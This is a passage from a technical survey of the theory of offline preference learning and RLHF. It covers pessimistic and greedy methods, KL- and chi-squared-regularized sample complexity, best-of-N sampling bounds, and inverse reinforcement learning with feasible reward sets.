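In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed a self-play method that trains the policy against an adversarial critic. According to Huang and colleagues, it has a single-policy guarantee without the convexity assumption, but it requires another unusual assumption, that for every policy π in the class, another policy π′ in the class expresses the true reward as (1/η) log(π/π′), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The method also solves about 1/ε² DPO-like problems to reach a loss of ε, or roughly 10,000 for ε = 0.01, whereas χPO and RPO each solve one.

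Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) subtract a separate penalty Γ(s, a) from each response's reward in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*. The best KL-penalized policy is then the ordinary DPO policy multiplied by exp(−ηΓ(s, a)) and rescaled, so a developer can apply pessimism to a finished model. They compute Γ from how often labelers compared each response with others, directly or through chains of comparisons, and prove that the resulting intervals contain the true rewards with high probability. The proof requires these chains to connect all of a prompt's responses to one another, which no language-model dataset provides. They tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a simpler ambiguity score in place of Γ, and preference accuracy stayed at 58 percent.

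Conformal prediction can also set the size of the uncertainty, by calibrating it on held-out data. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to DPO in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary DPO policy on part of the labeled comparisons.
2. On the other labeled comparisons, measure how improbable each outcome was under that policy, and set a threshold that a new outcome should satisfy with, say, 99 percent probability.
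3. For each new pair of responses, keep the outcomes that satisfy the threshold. The plausible reward gaps are those that give the kept outcomes a total probability of at least, say, 90 percent.
4. Train the final policy on unlabeled pairs to maximize its expected log-likelihood under the least favourable plausible gap.

With these settings, the plausible set for a new pair contains the true gap with probability at least 90 percent, provided the preference model is correct and the calibration data resemble the new pair. This guarantee holds for any number of calibration comparisons and requires no constant like c or κ.

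For pairwise comparisons, if only one outcome satisfies the threshold, the worst plausible win rate for that response is 90 percent, so the final step is DPO with a label of 0.9. If both outcomes satisfy it, every gap is plausible and the policy trains toward a 50 percent win rate. Both outcomes often satisfy it because people's choices are noisy. If the better response wins 80 percent of the time, keeping only that outcome misses 20 percent of results, so a 99 percent threshold can allow a single outcome for only about one pair in 20.

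Liu, Xu and colleagues bound the loss in KL-penalized reward by a sum of terms for the policy class, the width of the conformal sets and the number of unlabeled pairs. They also prove that for pairwise comparisons, the bias from the sets can persist however many unlabeled pairs the learner uses. This can happen because, under the rule, a pair whose true win rate is 97 percent keeps its label of 0.9 or 0.5 if the calibration doesn't change. The method is pessimistic about likelihood rather than the policy's expected reward, so the general argument for lower bounds does not apply directly.

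In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters ranked six responses to each of 3,000 test prompts. At the same requested coverage, the final policy's sets of plausible rankings were 2.8 percent smaller than DPO's, and its accuracy on pairs was 66.6 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for DPO. The experiment measures how precisely the model predicts preferences, not how good its responses are.

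### Pessimism at sampling time

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to pick the best of N responses sampled from π_ref, as PET does. The density ratio of this best-of-N policy is at most N, because a response is at most N times as likely to appear in N draws as in one. N therefore controls how far the policy can move from π_ref, much as η does in training.

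Take the reward model as given, with root-mean-square error ε under π_ref and scores between 0 and R. If a comparator π has a largest density ratio of C, then

J(π) − J(best-of-N) ≤ ε√C + R e^(−N/C) + ε√N.

The first term is the error on the comparator. The second is the chance that N draws are too few to imitate the comparator by rejection sampling, multiplied by the largest possible loss. The third is the error on the selected response, which grows with N because with more draws, the reward model is more likely to overrate at least one of them. With C = 10, ε = 0.02 and R = 1, the bound is smallest at about N = 40, where it is 0.21, and rises to 0.70 at N = 1,000.

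The loss itself can grow with N, as this bound allows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some problems the loss is at least 0.95 × √(Nε²/32), or about 0.17ε√N. The proof uses a response whose reference probability is at least 3/N, so it appears among the N draws more than 95 percent of the time. If that probability is exactly 3/N, a reward model can overrate the response by ε√(N/3) without its root-mean-square error exceeding ε.

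The chi-squared penalty can prevent this growth at sampling time as well. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward r̂ minus χ²/(2η) has the density ratio

π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) = max( 0, η (r̂(s, a) − λ(s)) ),

where λ(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A developer can estimate λ from the draws and then accept each draw with probability proportional to this ratio. The KL term is unnecessary, because there is no need to recover a reward from the policy.

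By the same argument as for χPO, the loss is at most 2ε√χ²(π) when η = √χ²(π)/ε. For a comparator with an average ratio of 10 and the same reward model, this bound is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the best choice of N. The improvement takes more computation. With η = 150, the density ratio can reach 151, so the developer needs about 700 draws to accept at least one with 99 percent probability. Further draws do no harm, because they bring the sampler closer to a fixed policy instead of extending the search for the highest score. But the guarantee still depends on ε, and the developer must choose η without knowing the comparator's coverage.

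## KL-regularized goals and the cases where pessimism is unnecessary

The guarantees so far judge a policy by its expected reward and treat the KL penalty as a training device. A developer can also make the penalty part of the goal, for instance because the reward captures only some of what people want and π_ref captures some of the rest. The regularized value of a policy is

J_η(π) = E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

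and its regularized suboptimality is the gap between this value and the highest one that any policy can reach. Under this measure, the number of samples needed can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and greedy methods have guarantees that they lack for plain reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout this section, unless a task has several steps.

### Why small errors cost so little

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy, π_η, is π_ref reweighted by exp(ηr) and divided by a factor Z(s) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows why:

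J_η(π) = (1/η) E_π[ log( π_ref exp(ηr) / π ) ] = (1/η) E[log Z(s)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_η).

The term with Z(s) is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π is π_η. The regularized suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is therefore exactly KL(π̂‖π_η)/η.

The regularized optimum can earn much less reward than the best policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and π_ref gives the better one 1 percent of the time. At η = 5, π_η gives it 60 percent of the time. Always giving it would raise the expected reward by 0.4, but the larger KL penalty would lower the regularized value from 0.18 to 0.08.

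A smooth penalty makes the goal curve near its maximum. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and η = 1. If the learner overestimates the gap by 0.1, it gives the better response 75.0 percent of the time instead of 73.1 percent, and the regularized loss is 0.00095. With an error of 0.01, the loss is about 0.00001. The probabilities shift in proportion to the error, but near a smooth maximum the loss grows with the square of the shift. Sampling errors are usually of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order 1/n.

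The expected reward without KL regularization has no such curvature. A greedy policy without a penalty switches abruptly from one response to the other, and when the true reward gap is about 1/√n, choosing the wrong response lowers the expected reward by about 1/√n.

### How pessimism keeps the coverage condition weak

To turn this into a theorem, the analyst has to bound the squared error under the right policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from an inequality for any estimated reward r̂ and the policy π̂ that is optimal for it:

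J_η(π_η) − J_η(π̂) ≤ η E_{π_t}[ (r̂ − r)² ] for some t between 0 and 1,

where π_t is the regularized optimum for the blended reward (1 − t)r + t r̂. The blend is the obstacle, because π_t depends on the estimation errors. An earlier analysis dealt with it by assuming that the data cover every policy.

Overestimates make the in-between policy dangerous. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response, where all true rewards are equal and η = 20, overrating that response by 1 lowers the regularized value by 0.69, because the learned policy then almost always gives that response, while underrating it by 1 lowers the value by 0.00000005.

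If r̂ never exceeds the true reward, the loss is at most η times the average squared error under the regularized optimum, π_η. As t rises from 0 to 1, π_t moves probability away from the responses that r̂ underrates most. These have the largest errors, so the average squared error under π_t falls. (Its derivative is η times the covariance of the error and its square, which cannot be positive when the error is never positive.) The average is therefore largest at t = 0, where π_t is π_η.

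The resulting method fits r̂ by least squares to observed rewards, subtracts a penalty from each response's reward, and reweights π_ref by the result. The penalty is proportional to D(s, a), where

D²(s, a) = the largest value, over functions g and h in the class, of (g − h)²(s, a) / E_ref[(g − h)²].

This ratio measures how strongly two reward functions can disagree about one response while they nearly agree on the data. For linear rewards it is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, with Σ now the average of φφᵀ over the data. Zhao and colleagues prove that for small enough ε the method needs about

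n = η D²(π_η) log 𝒩 / ε

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where D²(π_η) is the average of D² over the regularized optimum's responses and 𝒩 is a covering number, which counts the functions in the class up to a small error. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons with a version of D² for pairs. The method avoids FREEHAND's search for a worst-case reward for each policy, but computing D for a neural network is itself a search over pairs of functions, which developers can only approximate.

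Coverage still matters. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if C bounds the largest density ratio of π_η, every method needs at least order

C log 𝒩 × min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

samples on some problem, for η above 2.8, C between 2 and e^(η/4), and small ε. In their construction, each prompt has a common response and a response that appears in a fraction 1/C of the data. The common response is worse by just enough that π_η gives the two about equally often. The learner does not know whether the rare response's reward is slightly above or slightly below a known value, and it has only n/C records, spread over all the prompts, to find out. The minimum in the bound also shows where the fast rate begins. At η = 20 it applies only to errors below about 0.05, and for larger errors the familiar 1/ε² takes over.

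### The exact rate for separate rewards

The upper bound uses D² and the lower bound uses C, and these can differ by as much as the number of prompts times the number of responses. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap for S prompts with A responses each, when the learner estimates all S × A rewards separately. Their penalty depends only on how often each response appears. The loss is then of order

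- ηSAC/n if η is below about √(n/(SAC)), and
- √(SAC/n) if η is above it.

They prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for at least three responses per prompt. The small-η lower bound requires η above 2.8 and C between 2 and e^(η/4), and the large-η lower bound requires C between 4 and e^(η/2). With SAC = 30 and 30,000 samples, the switch from the small-η formula to the large-η formula comes near η = 32. At η = 5, the small-η formula gives 0.005, while the large-η formula would give 0.03.

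The corresponding rate for plain reward, which for one prompt is √(C/n), does not include the factor A. When η is small, the learner has to reproduce the whole distribution π_η, so errors on all responses add up. As η grows, π_η spreads over all the best responses in the proportions of π_ref instead of settling on one. In the hard problem of Ji and colleagues, two thirds of the responses are slightly worse than the rest. The regularized optimum covers the remaining third, so C is 3, but the learner must still sort many responses into better and worse. For plain reward, the comparator could be a single best response, whose density ratio would be A.

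### Other penalties change the price of coverage

The dependence on C comes from how strongly the policy reacts to a reward error. For a penalty E_ref[f(π/π_ref)]/η, raising one response's reward by a small x raises its probability by

η x π_ref / f″(π/π_ref),

before the other probabilities adjust. The loss is roughly this sensitivity times the squared error, summed over responses. With separate rewards, the squared error on a response is inversely proportional to how often it appears in the data, which gives the last column of the table.

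| Penalty | f(z) | Shift in probability per unit of error | Order of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | (z − 1)²/2 | η π_ref | ηSA/n |
| KL | z log z | η π | ηSAC/n |
| Forward KL | −log z | η π²/π_ref | ηSAC²/n |

This calculation is only a heuristic, but the papers prove upper bounds of all three orders, up to logarithmic factors.

The first row is a case of a general theorem by Zhao and colleagues for strongly convex f, meaning that f″ is at least some α > 0 everywhere. For such f, a greedy method that plugs the least-squares reward into the goal needs only about η log 𝒩/(αε) samples, with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism. A lower bound shows that this order is optimal. The KL penalty is not strongly convex in this sense, because its f″ is 1/z, which approaches zero as the density ratio z grows. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, overrating that response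 by 1 causes a loss of 0.69 under the KL penalty but only 0.00001 under the chi-squared penalty.

Simulations with 20 features and 100 actions showed the same contrast. Datasets with worse coverage consistently led to larger losses under a KL penalty, but under a chi-squared penalty the losses were nearly equal when there were many samples. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on images of handwritten digits, the difference under the KL penalty also shrank as the data grew.

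Forward KL reverses the arguments of the divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and so mainly penalizes a policy for giving little probability to responses that π_ref gives. Its optimum is π_ref/(η(λ − r)), where λ exceeds every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved the first 1/ε rates for this goal. The method is again pessimistic, but it needs a new proof because the average error is no longer guaranteed to decrease along the path of blended rewards. For general reward classes the bound is η C D²(π_η) log 𝒩/ε, where π_η is now the forward-KL optimum.

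The theorem assumes that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Forward KL stays finite when a policy moves probability to a response that π_ref never gives, so without this assumption the optimum can depend on responses that the data don't cover. The lower bound, ηSA/n for n above both 16SA and 4η²SA, uses a uniform π_ref. It confirms the dependence on n, η, S and A but leaves open whether C² is necessary. As with ordinary KL, the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

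### What the greedy policy pays

Under the KL penalty, a greedy learner can also reach order 1/ε. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fit the reward by maximum likelihood to comparisons and reweight π_ref by the estimate as it stands. Their argument rests on the shape of the candidate policies. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, both exp(ηr) and its average Z lie between 1 and e^η, so

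e^(−η) ≤ π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ≤ e^η

for every policy that could be optimal for some reward in the class. The in-between policy π_t is one of these. Its average squared error is thus at most e^η times the average under π_ref, and the data measure that average directly.

If π_ref generates both responses in each pair, the class has M functions and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that

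n = 6η e^(2η+1) log(M/δ) / ε

comparisons are enough. For data from another source, the bound gains a factor for how well the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref. No term measures coverage of π_η, but that coverage is built in. The penalty keeps every candidate policy within a factor e^η of π_ref, so all-policy concentrability holds automatically, at an exponential price. (Their second theorem, for preferences that no reward function explains, contains e^(8η).)

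With a million functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 3 billion at η = 5. At η = 20, a common setting for DPO, it is about 10²³. 100,000 comparisons guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 only up to about η = 0.8, and a billion only up to η = 4.5. In the example where π_ref gives the better response 1 percent of the time, π_η gives it 2 percent of the time at η = 0.8 and 48 percent at η = 4.5.

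The exponential factor can be reduced from e^(2η) to e^η. The proof of the inequality for π_t drops a term that, if kept, would replace the average squared error with the variance of the error. The variance excludes any error shared by all responses to a prompt, so one can compare single responses rather than pairs. The bound is still exponential in η, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether it has to be. In their simulations, greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods that explore optimistically, but those tests were online, with six actions and η = 1, where the exponential factor is small.

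*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, November 2026) proves that greedy estimation fails when η is large compared with log n. Its example is a single decision with a main action that π_ref takes half the time and that succeeds with probability 3/4. π_ref spreads the other half of its probability over m rare actions that succeed with probability 1/2, where m is about the number of recorded decisions. Most rare actions appear in the data once or never, and those that succeeded on their only trial look perfect. If success is worth 1, m is 2,000 and η is at least about 35, the greedy policy's expected regularized loss is at least 0.09, while a pessimistic method's loss tends to zero as the data grow. For larger m, the theorem requires η to be at least 4 log m, among other conditions.

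The problem resembles the earlier one with 20 poor responses, except that the learner observes outcomes directly and the loss includes the KL penalty. The problem is consistent with the upper bound for greedy learning because e^η is at least m⁴ here, far more than the number of records.

### Several steps and random transitions

Liu's main results concern tasks with many steps, a finite number K of state-action pairs and unknown transitions. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the task ends after any step with a fixed probability 1/H, so that H is the average length. The learner observes rewards and next states. If C is at least 4 and bounds how much more often π_η visits any state-action pair than the data do, every method needs at least order

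K C H³ × min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

samples on some problem, for small ε. This is the bandit rate with an additional factor of H³.

Liu's pessimistic method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if the distribution of recorded state-action pairs does not depend on the unknown rewards or transitions, and if η is at most 1/(1.4H). The second condition is restrictive. When H = 20, η can be at most 0.036, so π_η gives no action more than about twice its probability under π_ref. For any η, Liu proves a bound with H⁴ in place of H³, and the factor drops to H³ once every relevant pair has enough records.

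Often the data come from π_ref itself. If transitions are deterministic and the horizon is fixed, as when a language model writes text, π_η gives no trajectory more than e^(ηH) times its probability under π_ref. Random transitions break this bound. Imagine a chain of stages where moving on requires both a particular action and luck. The regularized optimum takes that action somewhat more often than π_ref at every stage, so its advantage multiplies along the chain, while the chance of getting through keeps shrinking. Liu proves that the loss of coverage follows a power law: an event with probability p under π_η has probability at least

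e^(−2.75ηH) p^(1+6ηH)

under π_ref. For η up to 1/(1.4H), the pessimistic method can therefore learn from reference data without any coverage assumption, and the number of samples grows like 1/ε to the power 1 + 6ηH. The power is 1.6 when ηH = 0.1 but 5.3 at the top of the range. Some increase in the power is unavoidable, though the proven minimum is much smaller, about 0.045ηH.

Whether pessimism helps under such a strong penalty is unknown. In Liu's simulation, with η = 1/(8H), the greedy method lost less than either pessimistic version.

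### Returning to plain reward

These results seem to conflict with the earlier failures of greedy policies, but the two sets of theorems measure different losses. For any comparator π, the definition of J_η gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J_η(π) − J_η(π̂)] + (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The bracket is at most the regularized suboptimality of π̂, and the last term is never positive. Therefore

plain suboptimality ≤ regularized suboptimality + KL(π‖π_ref)/η.

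Suppose the comparator's KL divergence is k and the developer wants a plain loss of at most ε. One way to achieve this is to keep each term in the bound at or below ε/2, which requires η = 2k/ε. If η is fixed, more data cannot remove the second term. This calculation follows from the bounds already stated.

Substituting this η into Zhao and colleagues' sample size for the pessimistic method gives about 4k D²(π_η) log 𝒩/ε². The fast rate is lost because η adds a second factor of 1/ε to the one from the curvature bound. The estimate assumes that D²(π_η) stays bounded as η grows, which can fail when the best responses are very rare.

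A direct argument avoids that assumption. If r̂ never exceeds r, the usual argument for a lower bound on the reward gives J_η(π) − J_η(π̂) ≤ E_π[r − r̂], so the loss without regularization is at most E_π[r − r̂] + k/η for every comparator π. Only the comparator needs coverage, and η can be as large as desired. The number of samples needed scales as 1/ε², as for other pessimistic methods.

With a chi-squared penalty, the greedy method's regularized loss is at most ηe², where e is the root-mean-square reward error under π_ref. This bound has no coverage coefficient because the regularized goal already penalizes the comparator π for leaving the data. Converting the bound to an unregularized one adds that penalty back, as χ²(π)/(2η). With the best η, the sum is √(2χ²(π)) × e, which has the same dependence on coverage as the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization.

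For the greedy policy with a KL penalty, the same substitution gives

n = 24k e^(4k/ε+1) log(M/δ) / ε².

With k = 1, a million functions and δ = 0.05, the greedy bound is about 10¹³ comparisons for ε = 0.2 and 3 × 10²² for ε = 0.1. This halving of ε multiplies the greedy bound by about two billion and the pessimistic bound by four. The variance argument would reduce the exponent from 4k/ε to 2k/ε, but the greedy bound would still be exponential in 1/ε.

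An upper bound of this size does not prove that greedy learning fails, since the true requirement could be much lower. But the two-prompt problem of Huang and colleagues gives a lower bound of the same type. In that problem, for every η, the KL-penalized policy can lose at least about 0.043/log n relative to a well-covered comparator. Guaranteeing a loss below ε thus requires at least e^(0.043/ε) comparisons, which is about 3 billion for ε = 0.002 and 6 × 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.001. The exponential dependence therefore does occur in the worst case, although the constant is far smaller than in the upper bound and the problem changes with n. The greedy policy in the four-action example has no penalty, which corresponds to an infinite η, so the fast-rate theorems do not apply to it.

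Greedy learning can still do well on plain reward when the best response stands out. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, ignoring the learned policy's probabilities. For comparisons of responses from π_ref, the expected loss in plain reward then shrinks exponentially with n, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough for a loss of ε. The rate resembles Chen and Tan's exponential rate, but Kang's result covers nonlinear rewards.

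Kang assumes that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward, and that under every function in the class, the best response to each prompt beats all others by a fixed margin. This margin is hard to guarantee with language models, because changing one word of the best response often gives another that is almost as good. The proof shows that a positive exponential rate exists but does not give its value, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many comparisons to collect.

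## Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrated behavior. Unlike a labeler, who judges both options in a comparison, an expert shows only the option they chose, so the learner has to infer what they rejected and how much worse it was. Demonstrations cover the expert's states and actions, so data from a good expert always cover a good policy but may cover nothing else.

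### One behavior, many rewards

Suppose a driver reaches a fork. The left road leads to a lake, the right road leads to a city, and the trip ends at either place. The driver always turns left. Three reward functions that explain this are:

| Reward function | Turning left | Turning right | Reaching the lake | Reaching the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Habit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
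| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy is optimal under the zero function, including the driver's. The destination and habit functions both give 1 for a trip to the lake and 0 for a trip to the city, so even a driver who sometimes turned the wrong way would behave identically under both. If roadworks later swap the two roads, the destination function rewards turning right and the habit function rewards turning left. No number of demonstrations at the original fork can show which is correct.

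Ng and Russell described all such rewards in 2000. In the form given by Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, a reward makes the expert optimal in every state exactly when

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − g_h(s, a) × 1[the expert never takes a in s],

for some function V and some g that is never negative. V is the expert's expected future reward, and g is the loss from an action the expert avoids. Along any trajectory the V terms cancel from one step to the next, so in expectation they add the same constant to every policy. Only g affects which policies are better. The destination and habit functions have the same g, equal to 1 for turning right, and differ only in V.

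The cancellation depends on the transitions. When the roads change, the expected value of the next state changes but the rewards don't, so differences in V no longer cancel.

### Learning from an expert's mistakes

An expert who never errs reveals nothing about the size of g, which could be 0.01 or 100. Mistakes are informative if the analyst assumes that costly ones are rarer. The maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced to IRL in 2008, assumes that the expert picks a whole trajectory τ with probability

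exp(r(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(r(τ′)),

where r(τ) is the total reward and the sum covers every trajectory from the same starting state. This is the first pick in a Plackett-Luce ranking of all those trajectories. Zhu and colleagues could therefore apply their pessimistic MLE to it, assuming linear rewards and deterministic transitions. Their Theorem 6.2 bounds the loss relative to the optimal policy by

c √( T²(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) × (linear coefficient of the optimal policy),

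where n is the number of demonstrations and T is the largest number of trajectories from any starting state. (The algorithm's confidence radius, as printed, contains T instead of T², but the error bound behind it requires T².)

Each demonstration is evidence that one trajectory beat all the others, so the covariance matrix in this coefficient averages over all pairs of possible trajectories, including trajectories the expert never took. This makes coverage less of a problem than with comparisons, but the factor T is very large. With two actions and 20 steps, T is about a million, and the required number of demonstrations grows with its square.

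This factor probably comes from the proof. If every total reward lies between −R and R, the standard large-sample formula gives a squared error in the data norm of at most about 2de^(4R)/n, which does not depend on T. Zhu and colleagues also expect splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons to improve the dependence on T. Computation is also feasible, because Ziebart and colleagues' method obtains the gradient from expected state frequencies without listing the trajectories.

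The factor e^(4R) is harder to dismiss, because the choices of a nearly perfect expert give little information about the rewards of the actions it doesn't choose. Comparisons with near-certain outcomes also give little information about rewards.

Zhu and colleagues also analyze a version in which the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)). The number of actions then replaces T in the error bound. They leave open how to make this version pessimistic because, as with action comparisons, Q* does not account for the learner's later mistakes.

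### Modeling choices one step at a time

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, avoid this obstacle by using dynamic discrete choice, a model from econometrics. A person in state s at step h picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q_h(s, a)), where

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + ρ E[V_{h+1}(s′)],

and V is the average of Q over the person's own choices. The discount ρ runs from 0, for someone who considers only the immediate reward, to 1, for someone who weighs the future fully. Unlike Q*, this Q accounts for the person's own future mistakes. The recorded trajectories also contain the next states, which lets the learner separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. The method, DCPPO, has three steps.

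1. Working backwards from the last step, fit Q_h to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, and compute V_h from it.
2. Take the fitted Q_h(s, a) minus ρ times the fitted V_{h+1} at the recorded next state, and regress it on the features of (s, a). The regression gives the estimated reward.
3. Plan with the estimated rewards and transitions, subtracting a penalty from each action's value. The penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data for that step plus a small multiple of the identity.

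Li and colleagues prove that with high probability the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of order

(1 + ρ) A d^(3/2) H² e^H √( log(dHn/δ)/n ),

where A is the number of actions. The theorem assumes that rewards and expected future values are linear in known features and that the data cover the optimal policy's features at every step. The learner must also know ρ. Apart from the factors A and e^H, the rate nearly matches that of pessimistic offline learning with observed rewards. An extension to kernel methods keeps the 1/√n rate if the kernel's eigenvalues fall exponentially, but the rate is slower if they fall polynomially.

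The factor e^H arises because Q can range from 0 to H, and people rarely choose actions with very low Q. It multiplies the required number of trajectories by e^(2H), which is about 485 million when H is 10 steps. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce the factor.

Under the theorem, the learned policy can outperform the person who supplied the data. In the earlier left–right task, going left earns 0.8, and going right leads to a choice between actions worth 1 and 0. A person with ρ = 1 makes the better final choice 73 percent of the time, so going right earns them 0.73 on average, and they go left 52 percent of the time. Their overall average is 0.77, and always copying their most frequent action would earn 0.8. The optimal policy goes right and then takes the better action, which earns 1. About 35 percent of the recorded trajectories do this, so DCPPO's reward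 approaches 1 as the data grow.

Choices identify only differences in Q within a state, so Li and colleagues also assume that one particular action has Q = 0 in every state. They describe this as having no effect on the rest of the analysis, which is true when ρ = 1 because the resulting error in the reward has the form of the V terms and cancels along every trajectory. If ρ is below 1, the assumption restricts the reward, because the person discounts the future but the learner's goal does not, and the terms no longer cancel. At the fork, for example, a driver with ρ = 0 responds only to the immediate rewards of turning. Their choices contain no information about the lake or the city, so the assumption sets the reward of both places to zero.

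### Recovering every reward that fits

Another line of work assumes that the expert is optimal. Since this leaves the reward ambiguous, the goal is to learn the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai learn the rule that turns each choice of V and g into a reward in this set, rather than listing the rewards.

Their setting uses trajectories from any behavior policy, with expert feedback at each state. The feedback is either an action sampled from the expert or a yes-or-no answer to whether the expert would ever take the recorded action. When the expert generates the trajectories, the recorded actions serve as the feedback. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from counts, substitutes both into the formula for r, and subtracts a penalty b_h(s,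 a). The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times (s, a) appears at step h, and is capped at order H for pairs that never appear.

With high probability, the estimate r̂ is then no larger than r anywhere, for every V and g at once. If the expert's expected reward under r̂ is also within ε of its expected reward under r, then by the usual argument for pessimism, the best policy for r̂ in the real environment has an expected reward under r at most ε below the expert's. This assumes the learner can plan in the real environment, for instance with a simulator. Planning from the same fixed data adds further error.

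For S states, Zhao and colleagues prove that RLP reaches accuracy ε on a chosen policy with about

H⁴ S C log 𝒩 / ε²

trajectories, plus a term that grows only as 1/ε. C is an average form of step-level concentrability, so a few poorly covered pairs do less harm than they would under a maximum. 𝒩 counts the functions V that the learner considers, up to a small error. Its logarithm is negligible for a single V and about S if the learner considers all of them. When the feedback consists of sampled actions, the theorem also needs a lower limit on the probability of every action the expert ever takes, since the learner could otherwise miss one.

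If the chosen policy is the expert's and every reward considered lies between −1 and 1, H³ replaces H⁴ and the lower limit is not needed. For trajectories recorded from a deterministic expert, C is at most 1, which leaves H³ S log 𝒩/ε².

Zhao and colleagues also prove that recovering the rewards for all V and g can require at least order H² S C min(S, A)/ε² trajectories. The general upper bound in that case is H⁴S²C/ε². The bounds depend on S, C and ε in the same way if there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, they differ by a factor of 100H², ignoring constants and logarithms. The upper bound still resembles the one for offline learning with observed rewards, apart from log 𝒩, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder in this sense.

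The guarantee holds for each V and g separately, but the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which pair is the expert's. If it sets both to zero, the guarantee is trivial, because the true counterpart of its estimate is the zero function, for which every policy is optimal.

RLP's penalty mainly accounts for uncertainty about the transitions. For problems too large for counting, other methods apply the same idea by fitting a model of the environment and penalizing actions whose consequences it predicts poorly. If the reward is known, the bound of Jin and colleagues applies, and the penalties along the expert's trajectories are small when demonstrations are plentiful. A learned reward introduces its own error, which the analysis must also control. In 2023, Yue and colleagues introduced CLARE, a conservative method of this model-based kind. That year, Zeng and colleagues recast reward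 estimation under dynamic discrete choice as two nested optimization problems, an approach that Li and colleagues note assumes a simulator of the environment.

### Inner and outer approximations

Requiring the expert to be optimal in every state, including states that nobody visits, is demanding for offline data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that a deterministic expert earns the highest possible expected total from the starting states. But even this set depends on where untried actions lead, so they prove that unlimited data cannot determine it if some actions are missing. They therefore define two sets that the data can determine:

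- The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with unlimited data from the same policies.
- The outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

The true feasible set lies between the inner and outer sets. Suppose the data contain only left turns, and consider a reward of 1 for reaching the lake and 0.5 for turning right. If the right road leads to the city, turning right earns 0.5 and the driver is optimal. If it also leads to the lake, turning right earns 1.5 and the driver is not optimal. This reward is therefore in the outer set but not the inner one. The destination function is in both, because at best the right road also leads to the lake, which makes the two turns equally good. If the reward for turning right were 2 instead of 0.5, the reward function would be in neither set.

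With finite data, Lazzati and colleagues' first algorithm, IRLO, substitutes the estimated transitions into these definitions, so its inner set may include rewards outside the true feasible set. Their second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this with a confidence set of transition models. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if it passes a test under every model in the confidence set, and removes a reward from the outer set only if every model rules it out. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates at every sample size. The learner can check in polynomial time whether a given reward belongs to either estimate.

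Both algorithms use one dataset from the expert and one from a behavior policy that sometimes takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The expert dataset only needs to be large enough to contain each of those states at least once. Let Z be the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavior policy can reach. Apart from logarithms and the cost of seeing each combination at least once, IRLO needs at most about

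H³ Z S / ε²

behavior trajectories. Here ε is a normalized distance between the estimated and true versions of each set. PIRLO's bound has an additional term of

H⁶ S / (p ε²),

where p is the smallest probability with which the behavior policy reaches any combination on the expert's path. With 20 steps and 100 equally common state-action pairs at each step, this term is 400 times as large as the first. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bound, so whether certainty about membership has to cost this much is unknown.

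One use for PIRLO is to check a reward produced by another method. A reward in the inner set is almost certainly feasible, and one outside the outer set is almost certainly infeasible. For a reward between the two, the data are not enough to tell. A reward in the inner set is not necessarily useful, however, since that set always contains the zero function.

### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

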